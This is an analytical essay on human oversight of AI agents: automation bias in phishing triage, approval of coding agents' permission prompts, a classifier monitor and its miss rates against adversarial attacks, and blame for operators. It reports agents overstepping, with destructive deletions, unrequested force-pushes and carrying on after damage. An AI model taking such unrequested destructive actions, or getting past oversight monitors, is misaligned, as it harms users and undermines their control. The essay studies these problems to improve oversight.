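The order of the emails also complicates the result for wrongly cleared emails. In the aware group, these always came after the five flagged emails, among a long run of harmless messages, so some analysts may have missed them because they had stopped expecting an attack. The blind group saw the same order without the verdicts, so its miss rate would separate the effect of the order from that of the verdicts, but the paper does not report it.

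The planted mistakes also differ from real ones. Bono made them from emails that the agent had classified correctly, which were probably easier than those it gets wrong in practice. A phishing email that fools the agent may well fool an analyst too. Both groups would then miss more phishing emails than they did in the trial, and the gap between them could be larger or smaller.

### Was it bias?

The verdict was real evidence, so a higher miss rate does not by itself show automation bias. An analyst who knows that "not malicious" is right 95% of the time should need stronger evidence to flag a cleared email than an analyst who has seen no verdict. The trial's points system determines how much stronger that evidence should be.

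Let *q* be the probability that an email is malicious. Calling it malicious earns 4*q* points on average, and calling it harmless earns 1 − *q*. Flagging is the better choice when

4q > 1 − q, or q > 0.20

A probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4. The agent's clearance puts the probability at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. The evidence in the email has to raise the odds from the second figure to the first:

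(1/4) ÷ (1/19) = 19/4 = 4.75

Whatever the analyst notices must therefore be at least 4.75 times as likely in a malicious email as in a harmless one. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30% of malicious emails and 10% of harmless ones link to a newly registered website, a ratio of three. An analyst without the agent who expects a fifth of the emails to be malicious would put the probability at 43% and should flag the email. An analyst who has seen the agent clear the email would put it at 14% and should let it pass. Both decisions are right, even though the second analyst will sometimes miss an attack that the first would catch.

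The calculation assumes that the agent is equally reliable on every cleared email and that the evidence in the email is independent of the verdict. But the agent had read the same email, so a strange link that it had already considered should count for less than 3 to 1. Something that only the analyst knows should still count in full. The calculation also assumes that analysts wanted as many points as possible, but their pay depended on rank and speed too. An analyst at the 50th percentile for both has a combined score of 0.25. If careful checking raised accuracy to the 70th percentile but lowered speed to the 30th, the score would fall to 0.21. The pay scheme could therefore favour following the agent even where the points alone did not.

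The threshold does not show whether the analysts followed the agent too often, but we can get a better idea by comparing the points they would earn on the 20 cleared emails, using the rates Bono reports.

| Way of judging 20 cleared emails | Points from 19 harmless emails | Points from 1 malicious email | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the control group did | 12.4 | 3.3 | 15.7 |
| As the aware group did | 16.3 | 2.2 | 18.5 |
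| Always agree with the agent | 19.0 | 0 | 19.0 |

The aware group missed more attacks than the control group but raised far fewer false alarms, and scored almost three points higher. Agreeing with the agent every time would have scored slightly more and taken less time. By the trial's scoring, therefore, the group as a whole did not over-rely on the agent. Individual analysts may have, and a more skilled group could have beaten 19 points by flagging only the emails with strong evidence against them.

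The best way to handle the cleared emails depends on how much a missed attack matters. Once catching an attack is worth more than about five times as much as avoiding a false alarm, reading the emails as the aware group did is better than agreeing automatically. Above about 14 times, the control group's more suspicious judgement is best. The real ratio could easily be higher. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, cite an IBM estimate of $4.88 million for the average data breach. If one missed phishing email in 10,000 led to such a breach, each miss would cost $488 on average. If a false alarm cost $15 of an analyst's time, the ratio would be about 33 to 1. The breach rate and the $15 are invented, but they show how the same behaviour could be sensible in the trial and over-reliance at work.

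Bono's description of the agent may also have influenced the analysts. "95% correct" is less impressive than it sounds, because an agent that cleared every email in the queue would have been right 80% of the time. He could have said, just as accurately, that the agent misses one attack in five, which might have made analysts more careful. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) says there are few studies of how such trust signals affect analysts' decisions, particularly where one kind of error does more harm than the other.

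### Leaving the cleared emails unread

Bono concludes that analysts need not see the emails the agent has cleared. He argues that they tend to agree with the agent about these emails anyway, so showing them brings little protection and takes a lot of time. Microsoft's documentation describes a product that already works this way. The agent resolves an alert itself when it judges the report to be a false alarm. When it judges the email malicious, it leaves the incident open, and its verdict serves as advice to an analyst.

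Analysts save a lot of work if they don't read the emails the agent clears. If 120 of 1,000 reported emails are malicious, an agent with 80% precision and recall flags 120 emails, 96 of them malicious, and clears 880, of which 24 are malicious. If analysts read the cleared emails and behaved like the aware group, they would catch about 13 of the 24 attacks and wrongly flag about 120 harmless messages. A SOC with other urgent work might reasonably decide that catching 13 more attacks does not justify reading 880 emails.

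But catching 54% of the wrongly cleared attacks is more than a minimal benefit, and closing cleared emails unread would reduce that to zero. Part of Bono's case is that analysts are less diligent about cleared emails, and the trial suggests that seeing the verdict may be the cause. Another remedy would be to hide the verdict. At the control group's rates, analysts would then catch about 20 of the 24 attacks, but they would also raise about 300 false alarms.

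A SOC could also have analysts read a random sample of the cleared emails. In this example, between two and three of every 100 would be malicious. Reading the sample would stop few attacks, but over several months it would show how many malicious emails the agent misses, which a team cannot learn from flagged emails alone. According to Microsoft, analysts can change a classification and have the agent store the reason as a lesson for similar emails. If they open only flagged emails, every such correction will teach the agent to clear more, which makes sampling more important. Microsoft keeps the reasons and logs for cleared emails, so a team can review them.

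The agent in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) follows a stricter rule for clearing alerts. According to its instructions, a "false positive" verdict closes the alert, and a person might never look at it again. The agent must therefore find a benign explanation for the activity or show that the alert itself contains nothing suspicious; finding no other signs of an attack is not enough. This rule should reduce wrong clearances but give analysts more work, and it does not restore human review of the alerts the agent clears.

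Microsoft sells the agent, and its employee Bono designed the trial, created the planted errors and analysed the results. Bono published the unfavourable 46%, and random assignment protects the comparison between groups from many kinds of bias, but it doesn't prevent bias in choosing which figures to headline or which groups to report. Ndichu and colleagues grade an earlier Microsoft trial of its Security Copilot as vendor or preprint evidence, which they separate from peer-reviewed field studies with analysts.

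Microsoft has since extended the agent, in preview, to some identity and cloud alerts, and cites improvements in "controlled evaluations". Bono's trial tested only emails that employees had already found suspicious. Attacks can be much rarer among other alerts. Ndichu and colleagues cite one SOC where attacks made up about 0.01% of daily alerts. An agent that cleared every alert there would be right about 99.99% of the time but would miss every attack.

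### How analysts use language models at work

Observational studies show what analysts do when no experimenter has planted an error or set a pay scheme. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examines 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security firm eSentire sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts mostly asked what a command did (31% of queries) or asked for help with a text (22%). They rarely asked for a verdict, and Singh and colleagues conclude that the analysts kept the important decisions for themselves.

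The setting encouraged analysts to ask GPT-4 for explanations and decide the verdicts themselves. GPT-4 often could not have judged an alert, because it had no access to the firm's systems and analysts were not allowed to give it confidential data. But an explanation can still determine the verdict. If the model describes a harmful command as routine maintenance, the analyst may close the alert on a false premise. The researchers did not assess whether the answers were correct, so the study cannot show how often this happened. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, says the next phase will use two years of data and include analysts' own accounts.

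*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes an arrangement closer to the one in Bono's trial. The researchers built an agent for a university SOC to investigate alerts and draft reports, each with a verdict and a recommendation. It could read the SOC's data but not change anything, and an analyst had to close every ticket. Six of the more experienced analysts used it on 108 tickets over about three months. They kept all or part of the draft text in 91% of the tickets but kept the verdict in only 67%.

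The agent and the analyst directly contradicted each other on seven tickets, all of which the agent had labelled "malicious" and the analyst closed as benign. The researchers considered only one of these a clear mistake by the agent. The agent labelled another 40 tickets uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as benign, often because they had information the agent lacked. Fifteen of the 26 concerned a connection that looks odd in isolation but is ordinary on a network where students run their own devices.

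Analysts rarely disagreed in the other direction. They raised two uncertain verdicts to malicious, and the study's counts imply that they accepted all 38 benign verdicts. Bono's trial found the same asymmetry, but here all 38 verdicts may have been right, since most alerts are benign. Nobody independently checked the tickets. If one in 20 of the benign verdicts had been wrong, as in Bono's trial, analysts would have accepted about two attacks as benign.

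Banstola and colleagues think their observations lessen the worry about excessive trust. They report that one analyst discovered an invented web address in a draft by asking where it had come from. Nothing else in the draft distinguished the address from a genuine finding, so this case doesn't show that analysts usually catch such errors. The analysts also had reason to be cautious, because the tool was unofficial and they used it at their own risk. Even so, one analyst eventually told the researchers, "I don't work tickets without the Companion."

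Practitioners elsewhere expect the same kind of error to become more important. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations and found that their concern shifts from false positives to false negatives as they hand more work to language models. The interviewers presented over-reliance as one of five risks, which may have made it more prominent. The study also records opinions rather than error rates. Most interviewees preferred assistance to automation in triage. The security chiefs were more inclined to automate, citing billions of alerts a day, and one had already deployed a language model to triage alerts about logins to the same account from two distant places within an impossibly short time.

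## Permission prompts: what developers approve when a coding agent asks

A coding agent's proposal is only advice until the developer clicks "approve" on a permission prompt. The agent then carries out the step itself, usually with the developer's permissions.

A permission prompt can arrive while the developer is thinking about something else, whereas a developer who asks a chatbot for a command is ready to look at it. The agent stops until the developer answers, and a developer may get dozens or hundreds of prompts in a day. Many agents also let the developer approve all similar commands in advance, so one click can cover steps that the agent has not yet proposed. After an incident, outsiders often cannot tell whether anyone saw the dangerous command, as with the Kiro outage at Amazon.

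### A dangerous command among ordinary ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test of how people answer these prompts. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew only that it was a coding study and that they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

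Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) stopped the command. Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, a setting in its coding agent Claude Code that replaces most of the prompts with a classifier (a language model that checks proposed steps). The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89.0%).

Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers stopped six that the classifier allowed. The other figures can be calculated by subtraction.

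| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the tester or the classifier could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. That is 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier alone and 76 points more than the tester alone.

The testers added so little partly because they missed many of the same commands as the classifier, which were apparently harder for people to recognise too. They refused 14.6% of the commands it blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed. If they had been equally good at both, they would have caught about 16 of the classifier's 116 misses instead of six.

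This calculation assumes that testers would have answered the same way with the classifier running. They might instead have trusted it and refused even less often, or read more carefully because they had far fewer prompts to answer.

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as they answer more prompts. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the two percentages come from different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been people who clicked quickly from the start. Anthropic does not report how many testers were in each group or whether it chose the position of the command at random.

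Fatigue probably explains much of the decline, but it does not explain most of the misses, because about five out of six testers approved the command even early in a session.

### How far the test applies to real work

The testers had nothing of their own to lose. Someone who approves the deletion of every file on a disposable test machine may not have read the command, or may have judged correctly that it didn't matter there. Developers have more reason to read a command when the files are their own. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated and the command was clearly dangerous, and both should have made them more likely to stop it. It is unclear which effect was stronger.

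Anthropic also makes the classifier it was testing, and it promotes auto mode as a way to let its agent run for hours. Test commands that closely resembled the classifier's list of forbidden actions would have made the classifier look better than it is. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a less favorable result on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. The classifier missed 17% of them, or about nine cases. Because the sample is small, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, later attacked the classifier with synthetic examples designed to get past it. Anthropic reports that the classifier missed 12% of those attacks before the company strengthened it and 7% afterwards.

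A high catch rate is also useful only if harmless commands still get through. In the earlier tests, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary steps from Anthropic's internal use. There is no comparable figure for how many harmless commands the 1,053 testers refused.

People did much better in an independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent took 18 actions, such as spending money, sending messages and deleting things, and seven of them went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action, a second left the decisions to an automated reviewer, and a third set rules in advance, choosing for each of four kinds of consequence whether the agent could always act, had to ask first,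 or could never act.

The 35 people who set rules let 148 of 245 overreaching actions go ahead, so they stopped about 40%. From the differences Yan reports, the people who answered every prompt stopped about 60%, and the automated reviewer about 54%. The people who answered every prompt therefore did about as well as the automated reviewer, and they stopped more than four times the share that Anthropic's testers did.

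The difference between the two experiments' results probably has several causes. Yan's participants answered at most 18 prompts and had no code to write in the meantime. More than a third of the actions were overreaching, so attentive participants kept finding something to refuse, whereas Anthropic's testers had one planted command in a session that could include more than 50 prompts. Yan's participants also had to compare an everyday action with a request, which takes no knowledge of programming. The 13.6% may therefore be closer to what people catch when dangerous requests are rare and they have other work to do, and people can catch more under other conditions.

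Setting rules in advance did not help, because people mostly put off deciding. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", so they faced the same decisions later as prompts. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, people approved 133 when prompted, and only 15 ran automatically under a rule.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. It had reported 93% in March 2026. Anthropic takes the higher figure as a sign that many users approve prompts without reading them. That may be true, but it can't be inferred from an approval rate without some idea of how many requests were dangerous.

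Suppose 1% of requests are dangerous, and users refuse 2% of the harmless ones because they want the job done differently. A user who caught every dangerous request would approve about 97% of all requests (98% of the harmless 99%). So would a user who noticed no danger but refused 3% of requests for unrelated reasons. More than 3% of requests would have to be dangerous for a 97% approval rate to prove that users approved some of them.

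They were probably rarer than that. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about a million steps that agents took through the company's public API, and Claude classified only 0.8% of them as irreversible. These steps came from many kinds of agent, not just Claude Code, but they suggest that most approvals do no harm. The rise from 93% to 97% may mean that users became less attentive, that the agent proposed better commands, or that the users who refused most often switched to another mode.

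Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. Anthropic sees this as evidence that people scrutinise plans more closely than commands, which is plausible because plans are written in ordinary language and come up far less often. But plans also contain more to disagree with. A developer may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, whereas a command that lists files or runs tests gives them little to object to. The gap between 39% and 3% therefore reflects what users are asked to approve as well as how carefully they review it.

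The settings people choose are stronger evidence that they find the prompts a burden. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules are very broad. For example, a rule that allows any command beginning with "python" lets the agent run any Python program it can write, including one that deletes files. About 62% of users had at some point switched off the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

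Approval fatigue therefore leads people both to read prompts less carefully and to switch them off. A user who has switched off every prompt catches nothing before it runs, so even a mediocre classifier is an improvement for that user. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined five commercial agents and found that they tended towards one of two extremes, either frequent prompts or automated review that users could hardly inspect or control.

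In its one comparison of actual harm, Anthropic used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, taken only from accounts whose owners had agreed to such analysis. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live company database.

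These are shares of flagged sessions, so they do not give the risk of an ordinary session. Suppose, with invented figures, that the safety systems flag 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then occur in 6.3 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, so auto mode would have the higher rate. Anthropic has not published the flagging rates. The comparison points the same way as the tester study but is much weaker evidence, because users choose their own mode instead of being assigned one at random. Some may keep manual approval for the work where a mistake would do the most damage.

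### Watching instead of approving

Developers who stop answering prompts may still supervise the agent by interrupting it. In Anthropic's usage data from late 2025 and early 2026, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with about 5% for people with around ten sessions.

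Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. Both trends fit that conclusion, although The Decoder reads the same figures as showing that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The rise in interruptions could also have other causes. People who approve every step have less need to interrupt because the agent already stops for approval, and experienced users may take on harder tasks that require more correction.

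Users often interrupt an agent for reasons other than stopping a dangerous step. When Claude sorted a sample of interruptions by cause, the most common was to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%). In another 17%, the user found the agent slow, stuck or excessive. Anthropic's list of common reasons does not include preventing damage.

Interruption also works only while the agent is still carrying out the action. A developer who sees the agent spend ten minutes on the wrong approach can stop it before it spends another twenty. However, a command that deletes a directory may finish before the developer has read it. Monitoring can therefore replace approval for slow or reversible mistakes, but it offers little protection against a single destructive command.

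Anthropic uses these findings to argue against rules requiring people to approve every action an agent takes, which it writes would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". The tester study supports this, since people can approve a command without reading it. But the usage data do not show that monitoring prevents more harm than approval does, because they record how often people interrupted the agent, not what would have happened otherwise. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in avoiding such a requirement.

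### Careful with code, less careful with commands

Developers who review an agent's code carefully may still approve its actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 64 (61%) often approved at least one type of action without close review. So did 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

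The 61% is less alarming than it may sound because it includes every respondent who often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share of all respondents who did so for a given type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside tools. A developer who examines every deletion but often lets the agent look things up online without close review would be counted. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that approving a familiar, low-risk action without a close look can be reasonable.

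Code and commands also call for different checks. A developer can take time to read and test finished code, but has to predict what a command will do before approving it, usually in the middle of other work. The command's effects may never appear in the code. For example, an agent can send a password to another server while writing a program that contains no trace of it. Only 20% of respondents kept or checked a record of what their agents had done, so many would have had difficulty discovering this afterwards.

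Developers who inspected diffs, which show the lines a change adds and removes, less often approved destructive commands, changes to production settings or access to sensitive data without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. Another possible explanation is that naturally careful people both inspect diffs and review risky requests closely.

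Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after adjusting for how often developers used agents and how long they had been using them. Developers who give their agents more freedom may see more go wrong, and some respondents may tick more boxes on every question. Hearing about incidents is unlikely to make people careless.

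In a second study, *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% that they skim them and 21% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that clicking "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of working faster.

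Most respondents are selective. About 77% look more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain higher privileges, and 64% do so when a request is unexpected. This is sensible when attention is limited, but it only works if developers can spot the dangerous request at first glance. Most of the 1,053 testers approved a clearly dangerous command when shown one. Both surveys rely on self-reports, which may overstate how careful people are because they tend to forget prompts they barely read.

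### Commands that hide their effects

Some prompts would mislead even an attentive reader. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 in which agents had damaged, deleted or leaked files, or could have done so. The user's review of the agent's actions was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 of these the user had turned on automatic approval, in 31 the prompt did not show what the command would do, and a few involved both.

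Developers often can't tell what a command will do from its text. A prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks like a routine installation, but approving it runs whatever code is in `setup.py`. In one reported case, an agent tried to delete a file named with a single tilde (~) and deleted the user's home directory. The command line treats an unquoted tilde as shorthand for that directory, but someone reviewing the command would have seen the file name they expected.

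An approval can also cover more than the step in question. Zhong and colleagues show a permission prompt from OpenAI's agent Codex for a short script that replaces one word in one file. One option is to stop being asked about `sed -i`, a command that edits files in place. A developer who chooses it to avoid another interruption also gives up the chance to check later edits made with that command to other files.

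Fatigue lowers the catch rate by reducing the share of wrong outputs that people check, while an uninformative prompt lowers it by reducing the share they could recognise by checking. In the tilde case, a reminder to read carefully would not have helped, but a list of the files about to be deleted probably would have.

The reports also show that it is risky to rely on noticing the damage later. The agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of the cases where its reaction was known. In the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user recovered, 40% involved permanent loss, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% were easy to fix.

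These figures do not measure how often prompts fail, because people post about files they have lost and rarely about a command they refused in time. The user was also not solely at fault in the 105 reports. The model's mistakes contributed to 168 of the 290 reports, and weaknesses in the software that runs the agent's commands contributed to 218. Within the 105, however, automatic approval appears more than twice as often as an uninformative prompt, so in most of these reports the user had given up reviewing commands before the damage occurred.

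Zhong and colleagues propose that users review a command's changes after it has run but before the changes become permanent. Their system keeps an agent's changes to files separate from the originals until the user accepts them, so the user can see which files changed rather than having to predict this from the command. Rejecting the changes cannot undo a password leak, so the system still asks before the agent reads sensitive files. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage. In the other three, they left the user to reject the changes, which a tired user might not do.

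### Reviewing changes to production

Despite its results, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. This seems odd from a company that found people stopping only 13.6% of dangerous commands. But the testers' figure describes one kind of review, and the value of a second check depends on what it adds to the first. Let *r* be the share of the classifier's misses that a person would stop:

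combined catch rate = 0.89 + 0.11 × r

In the tester study, *r* was six out of 116, or about 5%, which gives the combined rate of 89.6%. If a person stopped half of the misses, the combined rate would be 94.5%, and half as many dangerous commands would get through. For changes to a live database, that reduction could easily justify several minutes of a developer's time.

*r* could be higher for production changes, because a team may make few enough in a day that it has time to read each one, and because the developers have much more to lose than the testers did. Developers also know what they meant to authorise, which the classifier can only infer. In most of the misses on real cases that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For instance, if a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes)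 and the agent responds with a force-push, which can overwrite other people's work, the classifier may treat the request as consent. A developer who reads the command and knows what a force-push does would know that they hadn't agreed to it.

Anthropic's earlier account makes the same distinction, describing auto mode as a substantial improvement for people who have switched off their prompts, but "arguably a regression" for those who check every action carefully. The tester study suggests that the second group is small, but it does not show how many developers would carefully check the rare commands that could take down a live service.

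## Who is held responsible when a person followed the machine

A developer who approves a destructive command is often the last person who could have stopped it, and so the easiest to blame. Meta's spokesperson said the exposure there would not have happened if the engineer had done other checks, and Amazon blamed user error for both of its incidents. Such statements can mean that the person caused the harm, that they deserve blame for it, or that they should pay for the damage.

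When an engineer deletes old log files on an assistant's advice and loses audit records that the company had to keep, the engineer has caused the loss by running the command. The assistant's answer and the company's decision to store audit records among ordinary logs are also causes, because the loss would not have happened without both of them. To deserve blame, a person must also have done less than others could reasonably expect. If a colleague who knew the system had wrongly told the engineer that the files were safe to delete, the engineer would still have caused the loss but would deserve little blame.

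In many legal systems, an employer must compensate outsiders for harm that its employees negligently cause at work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. A court can therefore order a company to pay without finding that its managers behaved badly, and an engineer who pays nothing may still deserve blame.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the operator of an automated system can take the blame for a failure over which they had limited control, while the system keeps its reputation for working properly. The title compares the operator to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, except that the operator protects the technology.

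One of her cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Maintenance workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the cooling system. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. Backup pipes could not replace the water because someone had left a valve closed after a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed this. The operators also had no direct reading of the water in the steam generators and inferred it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they concluded that there was too much water and switched off the remaining pumps, and over a third of the core melted.

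Newspapers blamed the accident on human error. Elish agrees that the operators made it worse, but they acted on misleading readings in a control room that other people had designed. The plant's managers had known about the clogging for weeks but kept the reactor running, and they had told workers to test valves in a way that cut corners. The presidential commission that investigated the accident described such systemic problems, yet still wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident "except for human failures".

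Certification rules can also shift blame onto the operator. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and they stalled the aircraft. All 228 people on board died. Airbus knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this aircraft. Elish explains that under the certification standards an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so after that only the pilot can be at fault. A software company shifts blame in a similar way if it tells users to review every command its agent proposes, because any harmful command that runs then counts as the user's failure to catch it.

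Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a software error in the Therac-25 radiation machine led to six known accidents with massive overdoses, while the machine's display indicated that it had not delivered the dose. Newspapers and plaintiffs blamed the machine and its manufacturer. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, after investigators had already assigned fault to the manufacturer. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones to form mainly immediately after a well-publicised accident.

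Her most recent case fits that expectation. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat behind the wheel. The local police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. Two months later, federal investigators reported that the software had misidentified the pedestrian and that the car's own emergency braking did not work while Uber's system was driving. Uber settled with the victim's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash, and prosecutors later cleared the company of criminal liability. The driver, who had been looking down before the crash, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

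Elish chose cases that illustrate her idea, so they do not show how often operators take undeserved blame. They also involve much more time pressure than most advice does. The operators at Three Mile Island faced many alarms at once, and the Air France pilots had a little over four minutes. An engineer who gets a suggested command in a chat window can often wait until the next day to run it, or decide not to run it at all.

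### When blame is fair

The best reason to blame the engineer is that they were free to check the advice. A professional who could have read the documentation or tried the command on a copy of the system, but did neither, has skipped part of the job. The students in Skitka's study who had the monitoring aid all remembered afterwards that the gauges were accurate, so those who followed the aid's wrong directives seem to have been careless in the same way.

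Accident investigators sometimes apply a substitution test, which asks whether another person with similar training would probably have done the same in that situation. If so, replacing or punishing the individual will do little to prevent the same mistake. Zeltser's *Awareness Training Won't Protect Employees from Their Own AI Tools* cites a large survey in which 66% of respondents relied on AI output without checking its accuracy, so many engineers who skip a check are doing what a colleague would probably have done.

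The substitution test does not settle who is to blame, because a whole profession can be careless. Most drivers speed at times, but a driver who hits someone while speeding is still to blame. The test does show that the mistake was foreseeable. A manager who knows that people skip a check, but still makes it the only protection for a customer database, has also done less than others could reasonably expect. Blaming the manager need not reduce the engineer's blame.

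To be fairly answerable for following wrong advice, a person needs four things.

| Condition | What it requires | A case where it was missing or in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Long enough to check, without a penalty for being slow | A developer who has to answer a prompt every few seconds |
| Information | A view of what the step will do | The deletion command in which a tilde meant the home directory |
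| Competence | Enough knowledge to recognise the mistake | The Meta employee who asked a question because they did not know the answer |
| Authority | The power to refuse without being punished for it | An engineer whose manager tracks how often they use AI |

Each condition is a matter of degree, and people are sometimes to blame for lacking one. An engineer who changes a system they know they do not understand could have asked for help, and a developer who switches off permission prompts has given up available information. In other cases the employer is responsible. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* argues that scarce time and productivity targets push people from careful scrutiny towards routine acceptance, until it becomes rational to rely on the system. The article is commentary, but it describes how a company can keep a person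 responsible on paper while taking away the time they need to exercise that responsibility.

Skipped checks also explain only some of the mistakes that get through. Suppose, as before, that people could recognise 60% of wrong answers by checking but check only half of those. Out of 100 wrong answers, they stop 30. Of the 70 that get through, they would have caught 30 by checking and missed the other 40 anyway. "They should have checked" is therefore a fair criticism in at most 30 of the 70 cases, or 43%, and in fewer if some of the skipped checks weren't worth the effort.

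Someone who hears about a single incident cannot easily tell which of these cases it is. By then they know the correct answer, which makes the mistake look easier to recognise than it was. They also don't see the hundreds of times the same engineer was right to follow the same tool.

### Experiments on blame

The best-known experiments on how people divide blame between a human and a machine concern cars. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) told participants about crashes that killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a standby driver who was supposed to correct mistakes, and either could be a person or a machine. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each driver was to blame for the death and how far each had caused it.

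When only one driver made a mistake, participants mostly blamed that driver, and in the first experiment, whether the driver was a person or a machine made no reliable difference. When both were at fault, because the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the standby driver failed to intervene, participants in the first two experiments rated the person about 17 points higher than the machine.

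Much of this difference arose because participants gave the machine lower ratings when a person was also involved. In the second experiment, a fully automated car received an average rating of 75.6. A car with a person on standby received 59.5 for the same mistake, and a machine on standby behind a human driver received 48.5. Participants rated the car and its manufacturer similarly. A company that has a person supervise the machine may therefore receive less blame for the same fault, even if that person can do little about it.

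The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. In an experiment that used realistic newspaper articles, the gap in ratings between person and machine was 10.7 points. When the researchers repeated it with 2,000 people chosen to represent the US population, the gap was only 2.6 points, with an average rating of about 66. The smaller gap is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003), and it ran in the same direction in 33 of the 40 demographic groups, but few people would notice a difference that small when discussing who was at fault.

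Awad and Levine's team worries that juries will go too easy on manufacturers when both drivers make mistakes, leaving companies too little reason to improve their cars. The researchers compare this with the period before the 1960s, when courts attributed crash injuries to drivers and car makers had little reason to design cars that protected occupants. New rules eventually forced them to do so. A gap of 2.6 points makes this concern reasonable but not well established. Participants also judged short hypothetical cases, whereas jurors hear from lawyers and expert witnesses for days.

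An engineer who follows wrong advice is in some ways like the standby driver in the car experiments, because the machine makes the first mistake and the person fails to correct it. But the engineer also carries out the harmful step, and people often judge a harmful act more severely than a failure to prevent the same harm. They may therefore blame the engineer more than the car experiments suggest. However, the engineer can say that they acted on a recommendation, which a driver who was looking away cannot.

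There is some evidence that this excuse works. *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022), a project presented at MIT, reports that when a decision turns out to be racially biased, input from an AI diffuses the perceived responsibility of the people who used it. This is compatible with the car experiments, since a person with an AI adviser can seem less responsible than a person who decided alone and still seem more responsible than the AI. A biased decision about people is also a different kind of wrong from deleting the wrong files. How observers would judge an engineer in Meta's position has to be inferred from these related cases.

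### Whether accountability makes people check

Holding people responsible might be worthwhile even where the blame is partly unfair, if it makes them check more carefully. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether it does in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), using the same kind of simulated flight task as in their earlier work. They made participants accountable for different parts of the task. Those accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors.

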